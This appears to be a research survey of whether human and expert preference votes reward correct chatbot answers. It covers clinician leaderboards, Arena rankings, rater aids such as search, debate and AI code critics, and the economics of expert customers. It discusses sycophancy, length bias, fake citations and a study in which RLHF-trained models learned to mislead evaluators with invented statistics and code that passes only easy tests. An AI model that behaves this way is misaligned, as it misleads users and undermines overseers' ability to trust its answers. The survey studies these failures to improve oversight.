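Training can exaggerate raters' tastes, whereas a leaderboard only records them. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally correct answers 55% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer one higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The chatbot can get that higher score on every question by writing more, including on questions it can't answer.

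*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters in a set of Anthropic's preference data tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

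### Clinicians' votes beside their safety scores

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected votes and safety scores from the same clinicians. On a platform called MOOVE, at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries cast 26,804 votes between pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 marks a clinically meaningful failure. (An ICLR 2026 workshop version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, drew the same conclusion from 18,685 votes.)

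The study covers 13 models and gives scores for 12. These are seven of them:

| Preference rank | Model | Bradley–Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
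| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Clinicians' favourite model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of all twelve. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that a preference ranking is a poor guide to safety. The full table supports them, since the correlation between a model's preference score and its harmlessness failures works out at about −0.06, or practically nothing. (One of the paper's figures gives −0.61, which doesn't follow from the table.)

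The comparison between models is unreliable, though, because they answered different questions. Only models that can read images got questions about ECGs (traces of the heart's electrical activity), and clinicians found a failure in 89.9% of those answers. That probably accounts for much of GPT-4o's 35.4%. The top two, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, got no ECGs, so ECGs can't explain the gap between them, but other differences in their questions might.

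A better test is whether the same clinician who preferred an answer also scored it as safer. Elhassan and colleagues could check this for about 5,160 votes, and their rates imply the following split:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Scores equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

The paper emphasises that the chosen answer was no safer in 46.0% of votes. But nearly all of those votes are ties. When a clinician scored one answer as less harmful than the other, they chose the less harmful one about 93% of the time, and for accuracy the figure is about 97%. That is much better than the title *Preferred, Not Safer* suggests. (It may be too good, because a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.)

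Even with such careful voters, a ranking can hide many failures, because a harmful answer loses a model one vote, the same as a clumsy answer does. Suppose 18% of a model's answers are harmful and it loses every one of those votes. If it wins 65% of the rest, it still wins 53% overall and ranks in the top half.

In the tied votes, something other than harm or accuracy must have decided the outcome. Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the votes from two sets of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a prediction no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one. The clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, and "surface" features, meaning length, clarity and completeness, reached 0.588. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two sets overlap heavily. Completeness is also an odd "surface" feature, because an answer that leaves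 out a warning is both incomplete and unsafe. These results show that presentation mattered beyond what the safety scores captured, but not that clinicians cared more about presentation than safety.

The preferred answers were also longer, and long answers failed about twice as often as short ones (49.6% against 24.1% on accuracy). Length itself may not cause the failures, since longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong and hard cases may need longer answers. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Long answers failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time and short ones 22.6%, yet no model failed on harmlessness more than 18.0% of the time.

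Elhassan and colleagues propose a corrected ranking that switches a clinician's vote to the other answer if the clinician scored that answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. Based on the figures above, this reverses at most about 6% of votes. They report that it materially changes the order of the models, which suggests that many of them were close together before the correction.

### What clinicians say they like

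In MedArena, unlike in MOOVE, clinicians ask their own questions. Wu and colleagues check the clinicians' credentials, usually through Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, or a national provider number. By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Half of the votes took less than 55 seconds. Clinicians who ask real questions may not know the answers, so expertise probably helps less here than on test questions they could answer unaided.

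Voters could explain their choices, and did so for 153 of the 1,571 votes. About a third of the explanations praised an answer's depth and detail. According to the abstract, clinicians cited depth and clarity more often than factual accuracy, but in the results section accuracy ranks second, at about a fifth of explanations, ahead of clarity. Both sections put depth ahead of accuracy, but the difference is perhaps twenty comments. A language model sorted the comments into categories that overlap. For example, one comment under "depth and detail" praised instructions that took the patient's psoriasis into account, which could also count as clinical accuracy.

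Wu and colleagues also tested whether style drove the ranking. They added terms for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations to the Bradley–Terry formula to separate the effect of style from that of the model. The ratings with and without these terms correlated at 0.96, and they conclude that the ranking is stable.

An earlier Stanford lecture by some of the same researchers, *MedArena.ai* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2025), reported a median length of 4,385 characters for preferred answers and 3,725 for rejected ones. The slides call the difference "very significant" and list bold text and lists as significant confounders. In the final paper, the gap is nearly the same (4,386 against 3,804) and bold text still predicts votes, but length doesn't once the formula includes the other terms.

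Both accounts can be true, but the correlation of 0.96 makes the ranking seem more stable than it is. The correlation is high partly because a few models were far below the others with or without the correction. With the correction, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved into first. The correction may also miss some of the effect of length. If one model nearly always writes long answers, the formula can't separate a preference for that model from a preference for long answers, and it may attribute the effect of length to the model.

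Clinicians don't always prefer longer answers. One voter called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and wanted a brief one. In the lecture, the researchers attributed some of Gemini's wins to its summarising "like a clinician" and some of GPT-4o's to its thoroughness, though they also found GPT-4o vague and wordy.

The two rankings based on clinicians' votes disagree about GPT-4o. It was near the top on MedArena, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, but last on MOOVE, behind both. The questions and model versions may differ between the two rankings.

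Physicians also prefer AI answers to those of other physicians, at least when the human answers come from an internet forum. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026), 52 physicians ranked anonymous answers to questions from Reddit's r/AskDocs, and GPT-4's answer ranked above the forum doctor's in 118 of 150 comparisons. The nine physicians with more than 15 years in practice also ranked the forum doctors' answers last. Nobody checked the answers against a ground truth, so the rankings show only what physicians preferred.

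### Support that agrees too readily

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a friend cancelled dinner because the friend doesn't care about them. The chatbot can comfort them, suggest other reasons for the cancellation, or agree that the friend doesn't care. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) calls these behaviours soothing, reframing and endorsing. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist.

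Both roles made the answers more soothing. The friend answers endorsed the writer's view more often and reframed it less, while the therapist answers did the opposite. The researchers then showed 90 of the answers to 94 American adults recruited online, each of whom read three answers to one post. These lay raters rated the friend and therapist answers about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

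Two people with clinical training, from a university counselling programme, coded 60 of these answers. Both saw endorsement in 30 instances, and the majority of the lay raters caught 18 of those (60%). Where the experts agreed that a behaviour was absent, lay raters saw endorsement 14% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3.

Chi and colleagues call endorsement a blind spot of preference-based evaluation. But the same calculation gives a d′ of about 1.3 for soothing and reframing too, so lay raters could tell whether endorsement was present as well as they could for the other behaviours, but needed stronger evidence before saying that it was. The 60% is also a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%, and the experts agreed only moderately about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40).

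The study can't show that experts would have preferred different answers, because the experts coded behaviours and didn't rate helpfulness. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since sometimes the friend really doesn't care. The lay raters were reading about strangers' troubles, and a person in distress might be even less inclined to mark down an answer that takes their side. But training a model on these helpfulness ratings would not discourage the habit of agreeing.

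### Leaderboards for expert users

The best-known voting site is Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena. Anyone can vote there, and it doesn't check who they are. In November 2025 it added a separate ranking called Arena Expert, which uses only the hardest prompts from users it considers expert. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the two rankings for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 and correcting for style.

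Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored nearly the same on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440. By the formula, Opus would win about 49% of its comparisons with Grok on general prompts and about 65% on expert ones. Someone using the general list to choose a model for specialist work would have seen no reason to pick Opus.

Most models' scores changed much less. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, and the others had a median loss of 9. That 24-point gap changes the expected win rate by only about 3.5 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 29 to 39 points, and Google's small Gemma models lost 48 on average.

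The voters' expertise may not explain these differences. According to Arena's help page, the expert ranking covers "prompts created by expert contributors". Those prompts may be harder, and a hard prompt gives a strong model more chances to beat a weak one, whoever is voting. To separate the effect of the voters from that of the prompts, Arena would need experts and laypeople to vote on the same pairs of answers. It would also need known correct answers to those prompts to tell whether the expert ranking follows correctness any better than the general one.

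Scale AI, which supplies human feedback to AI developers, knows more about its voters. Its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, draws on people who work on its own platform. The company says it can verify their profession, education, age and country, so readers can see how people like themselves rank the models. For *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company sorted users into 12 professional groups by the latest job title on their résumés. From more than 100,000 side-by-side comparisons, they conclude that profession strongly shapes which models people prefer. But people in different professions also used the models for different tasks. Lawyers mostly asked for help with drafting, while people in science and engineering mostly asked for help with solving problems, so some of the difference in votes may come from the difference in tasks.

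Style influences professional voters too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* finds strong preferences for longer answers and for formatting. It finds no consistent advantage for thinking models in everyday conversation, unlike Arena's expert ranking. In November 2025 Scale AI also reported that Showdown users consistently placed GPT-5 well below other models. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5 was less accurate, since the physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study rated it the most accurate of the three models they saw, while the laypeople found it the hardest to read.

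### Training a model to win approval

Voters' preferences cause more harm if training teaches a model to exploit them. The best-known attempt to demonstrate this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Its models are long out of date, but its experimental design is still relevant.

Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, small for the time, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The rewards were meant to approximate human approval. For the story task, they trained one reward model on public votes from Chatbot Arena and another on earlier raters' judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people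 checking code mostly try a couple of easy cases.

People then judged answers the models gave before and after this training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Hit rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53% → 30% |
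| Story, earlier raters | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59% → 35% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70% → 52% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more accurate, but people approved more of them and caught far fewer of the wrong ones. When the training reward came from earlier raters, people misjudged 58.5% of the story answers, which is worse than chance. People spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before, so reduced effort doesn't explain the errors.

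The trained story model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations, and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58%, but only the untrained model's program failed the first test an evaluator tried.

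The evaluators had limited expertise. For the stories, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They were good readers, but the questions required only time to read the story, not professional knowledge. Ten students of computer science or electronics with Python experience evaluated the programs, so their expertise was at student level. Wen and colleagues didn't compare stronger and weaker evaluators, and senior engineers might have noticed more errors.

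Later work cast doubt on the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran one of the story experiments. They found that the training software had cut each story to about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that the cuts had made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the story. So the chatbot usually couldn't find the right answer, the reward model couldn't have recognised it, and the chatbot could only learn to sound convincing.

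Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both, moved to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Training now raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, the version with earlier raters or the programming task. (In that task the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which also makes good programs harder to write.)

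The original researchers defended their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a fair description of many raters, but their paper doesn't mention either choice and presents its setup as standard practice.

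After this exchange, the 2024 numbers are poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the feedback comes from a source that can't check the answer. In the repaired experiment, a reward model that had access to the story trained the chatbot to be right more often, even though the votes behind it came from anonymous members of the public. If access to the evidence matters this much, an expert rater who votes after 55 seconds without looking anything up may teach a model less about correctness than a layperson who has the source open. That is a guess, because none of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on expert votes and on lay votes.

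Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry, saying that products trained on feedback from their own users have already learned to mislead those users. But they distinguish this from training on the judgements of hired raters.

The problem is likely to persist with citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that merely looks sourced, and that collecting preferences usually skips this laborious step. On MedArena, one clinician noticed that a reference didn't exist. But only one of the ten scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study set out to check citations before they had a checklist, and votes cast without checking would reward an invented reference as much as a real one.

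## What helps raters catch more errors

When Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave their scientists a checklist, many more reported faulty citations, even though their knowledge of the subject hadn't changed. Other aids might let laypeople catch errors that usually take an expert to find. Most researchers who test such aids recruit laypeople, so there is less evidence on whether the aids also help experts.

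### Search results

A layperson who looked up the pancreatic diet advice would soon find Pancreatic Cancer UK's page contradicting it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested how much this kind of check helps. For each of 54 general questions, they had language models write a correct answer, a slightly wrong one and a badly wrong one. 560 American adults each rated nine answers for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. Some saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results, and some had to run a search themselves.

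| What participants had | Correct answers | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

With either kind of search, the gap in scores between correct and slightly wrong answers roughly doubled. But the slightly wrong answers still scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, so participants leaned towards believing them even with the evidence on screen.

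About nine in ten of the results contained a correct answer, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the results lack one. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online could make misinformation more believable.

Searching helped less on harder questions. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-option questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list from GPT-4 of things to check. For example, when a question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list suggested looking up the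 word for "cry" in each option.

Participants with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74% correctly. Neither group did better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers every time. Domain experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. Ten other people who researched the questions without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study.

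Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any of its claims took this as support for its conclusion. A wrong answer to a legal question may state five things correctly and get the sixth wrong, and a reader who confirms the first five will feel surer of it. The dermatologists who trusted passages on the right topic may have made a similar mistake.

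### The AI's evidence without its verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied which parts of an AI's fact-check a rater should see. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical lay rater. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people working alone did better.

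On those 280 sentences, raters who saw the checker's search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the checker's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

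Quoted evidence stopped helping once raters had practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%, and showing them the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. If experts resemble practised raters, they would gain less from such aids than laypeople do, and a confident verdict would reduce their accuracy more. This is a guess, because Jain and colleagues tested no experts. The 7.6-point gain is about half of the 14-point gap between experts and laypeople on *MedHalu*'s clearest questions, though the tasks differ and some of the weaker raters may have dropped out.

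### Arguments for both answers

A rater who sees only the AI's argument for its answer has no opposing argument to compare it with. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each and a GPT-3.5 chatbot to discuss them with. When asked directly, the chatbot got three of the four right. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

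Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, still below the chatbot's 75%. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the chatbot was wrong, the people who had read both arguments did clearly better. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

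Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone got the answer right even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. They warn that these strategies won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent, and newer models probably contradict themselves less.

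Other experiments with two-sided arguments have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), laypeople's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate between two AIs, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after they consulted a single AI adviser. Jain and colleagues found that a short debate neither helped nor hurt their raters, who may have ignored it. Different comparisons may explain part of the disagreement. In several earlier debate experiments, the single adviser was told to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, which makes it easy to beat, whereas Recchia and colleagues compared their aids with a model that gave its honest best answer.

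In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed laypeople a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's top answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct.

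### AI critics for code

An AI can also look for faults in an answer and list them for the rater. *FindTheFlaws*, an earlier paper by Recchia and colleagues, describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms.

OpenAI then tried this on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. In one example, the code was supposed to open files only inside a folder named "safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, a flaw that a quick run wouldn't reveal.

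The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code and asked other contractors to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

But the critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues call its rate "still quite high". Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they didn't believe reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone, but more than unaided reviewers. They caught about as many real problems as the critic alone, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

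CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without criticism, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some second raters may have believed an invented fault.

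Professional developers gained much less in an independent test. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review programs with planted problems, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. The developers found a median of 50% of the problems whether or not they started from GPT-4's review. Those reviews contained 42% of the problems on average. If the developers had kept those problems and still found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they focused on the lines GPT-4 had commented on and found hardly anything else.

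The AI review didn't save time either, since reviews took 56 minutes on average with it and 42 minutes without it. When the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted problem and told them it was automatic, the developers kept nearly all of it but still needed 57 minutes because they had to check each comment. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after developers have finished their own.

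OpenAI's later code reviewer can read the whole project and run the code, which helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some detection for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. By their reasoning, a comment is worth showing only if

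$$P \times S - V - (1 - P) \times F > 0,$$

where P is the chance that the comment is right, S the cost it would save, V the cost of checking it and F the further damage from a false alarm. Suppose that checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour is then worth showing if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. For a bug that would cost 20 minutes, the chance has to be 67%.

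Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the review tool's comments, which suggests that many comments are useful, though developers may also make a change just because the tool suggested it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. False alarms have kept falling since, at least in security work. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that they fell by more than half during testing.

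AI critics may be less reliable when nobody can run the work being judged. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose the sounder of two plans for a machine-learning experiment, one of which contained a planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choice depended partly on which plan came first.

### Warnings

Warning raters that the AI makes mistakes is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Nahar and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which a warning helped people distinguish invented content from genuine content. But Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the checker could mislead them, and the raters still relied on it too much. In Virk and Liu's study, half of the sales and marketing professionals who read the note missed the untested prices. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers planted faults in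 human-written code and labelled parts of it as AI-written. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but scrutinised it no more closely.

A general warning would mostly make people more willing to object, as general distrust does. Warnings on particular answers could work better if they usually appear on the wrong ones. These warnings could be based on the AI's own confidence. That confidence was informative for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, but when Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to detect deception, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

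Warnings that miss too many errors can be worse than no warnings, because raters start to assume that unmarked answers are safe. Suppose a rater normally catches 60% of errors. With warnings, the rater catches 90% of marked errors but only 30% of unmarked ones, because they check unmarked answers less carefully. If the warnings mark 80% of errors, the rater catches 78% overall. If they mark only 40%, the rater catches 54%, which is fewer than without warnings.

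### More raters

Several raters can vote on each answer. If three raters are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1 - p).$$

| Each rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 85% | 94% | 97% |

Taking a majority vote improves accuracy a lot when the raters are good and very little when they are nearly guessing, and it slightly lowers accuracy when they are usually wrong. On *MedHalu*'s clearest questions, a vote among five independent laypeople would reach about 80% accuracy, almost the level of one expert. On the vague questions, where a single layperson was right about half the time, extra votes would barely improve accuracy.

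Raters share blind spots, which limits how much a majority vote helps. Suppose three raters each judge 95% of the easy half of the answers correctly but 45% of the hard half, where the errors are persuasive. Each rater is right 70% of the time, and the majority is right about 71% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 78% of the time.

In Jain and colleagues' data, the majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, up from 75.1% for a single rater. This was well below the roughly 90% that five equally accurate, independent raters would have reached. In Xu and colleagues' tests, voting added 11 points on questions that people could look up, 6 on GPQA's hardest science questions, and nothing on one of the tests of deception.

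Adding people to a stronger model can help even less. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of Xu and colleagues' items, and handing its doubtful cases to people raised this to 69.3% at best, a gain that could be due to chance. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the items, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were. All participants were laypeople, and experts would presumably have corrected more of the model's errors on the specialist questions.

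When raters list errors instead of giving a verdict, majority voting can discard many of the errors they find. The doctors who annotated accounts of hospital cases each caught perhaps 43% of the errors. If three of them worked independently, about 81% of the errors would be on at least one list, but only 40% would be on two or more. Combining the lists keeps every error found, but it also keeps every false alarm, so someone has to check the results.

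An AI assistant can lead raters to miss more of the same errors. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. If all raters start from the same AI review, they will all likely miss the errors that the AI missed, and taking a vote won't catch them.

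## Whether expert customers push commercial models towards correct answers

Checklists, searches and second opinions help only if somebody wants the errors found. A developer might, because wrong answers could drive customers away. This seems most likely when most of a product's customers are trained in the field it serves.

Suppose a chatbot for doctors recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner. The developer loses nothing unless a doctor notices. The doctor also has to care enough to report the error or switch to a rival, and the developer has to trace the report or the lost customer to the wrong dose. Even then, the developer will correct the model only if the correction is worth more than it costs.

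Many errors never get corrected. If doctors notice 30 of every 100 wrong answers, roughly the rate in Biro's study, and report one in ten of those, and the developer can trace half of the reports to a cause, only one or two of the 100 errors lead to a correction. Only the first of these rates is based on evidence. A popular product gets millions of questions a month, so the developer will probably still learn of an error that many doctors encounter, but may miss a rare one.

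Professionals have more reason to complain than most users because they are responsible for the result. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Jeff Tangney, who runs the doctors' network Doximity, as saying that doctors worry less about academic tests than about whether a tool is "putting me and my license at risk". But when a doctor stops using a chatbot without complaining, there is no record of why.

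### When experts are outnumbered

A general chatbot serves everyone, and its developer may see only the pooled feedback. Suppose that 10% of users are experts who pick the correct answer of a pair 80% of the time, and that the other 90% pick it 55% of the time. The pooled figure is

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.55 = 0.575.$$

Correct answers get 57.5% of the votes, compared with 55% without the experts. A reward model trained on these votes would score correct answers about 0.3 higher than wrong ones (ln(0.575/0.425)). If only the experts had voted, the gap would be about 1.4. If voters also picked the longer of two equally correct answers 57.5% of the time, the model would score a long wrong answer as high as a short correct one.

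When the wrong answer is more appealing, the pooled votes can favour it. If lay users pick the correct answer only 45% of the time, the pooled figure is 48.5%, and training would favour the wrong answer. Experts would have to make up more than a seventh of the voters to reverse that.

A developer can avoid the problem by counting the experts' votes separately, as long as it knows who they are. When only professionals use a product, their votes are already separate, so medical and legal tools are the best places to look for pressure from expert customers.

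### Informed buyers in other markets

Economists have studied a similar question about prices. *Bargains and Ripoffs* (Salop and Stiglitz, 1977) describes shops that sell the same product to two kinds of shopper. Some find out which shops are cheap, and the rest choose a shop at random. If enough shoppers are informed, an expensive shop loses too many sales and every shop charges the low price, so uninformed shoppers benefit too. If too few are informed, some shops can survive by charging the uninformed more.

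Something like this could happen with a chatbot, because if doctors got a developer to correct a model, patients using the same model would get the correction too. But a developer can sell professionals a separate version and leave the public with the old one. Another difference is that shoppers can see a price, while a chatbot user may never learn whether an answer was right.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reviews the economics of "credence goods", whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. A driver whose car runs well after a repair doesn't know whether it needed the new part. A patient who recovers after following a chatbot's advice is in the same position. In the paper's model, sellers can still behave honestly under certain conditions, for example when customers are alike, are committed to one seller, and can either verify which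 service they received or hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. Chatbot users often can't verify the service or hold the seller liable.

Experts shop differently when they can judge a product. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) found that pharmacists bought national brands of headache remedy 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper, even though store brands contain the same active ingredient. Pharmacists' knowledge saved them money but didn't eliminate the price difference for other shoppers. Chatbots are also harder to judge than headache remedies, because a doctor has to evaluate each new answer, while a pharmacist only has to read the label.

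### OpenEvidence and its users

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' questions with a summary and links to medical research. It is probably the largest AI product with a mostly expert user base. The published figures on how many doctors use it differ widely:

- The company estimated that 40% of US doctors used it daily, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.
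- The company later claimed more than 65% monthly and more than 50% daily, according to the investment research firm Sacra. The 65% that NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* gives for April 2026 also comes from the company.
- In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by the career service Offcall, 45% used it, according to Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.
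- In a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, 36% used it and 83% used ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*.

Most of the differences come from what each figure counts. Daily use is lower than monthly use, the surveys are older than the latest company claims, and six of the seven countries in the March survey are outside OpenEvidence's main market.

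A JAMA study based on the platform's own records found 703,265 active users in June 2026, counting physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners together, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, equates 40% of US physicians with about 400,000 people, so 65% would be about 650,000. That leaves only about 50,000 physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Either few of them use the platform, or the 65% figure is too high.

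These users are less expert than their job titles suggest. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a Swiss physician's summary of the JAMA study, reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the doctor's specialty, fell outside that specialty. Doctors presumably ask most about what they know least, which is also where they are least able to spot a wrong answer. About 90% of users came back from one month to the next, so they must find the answers useful. (Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.)

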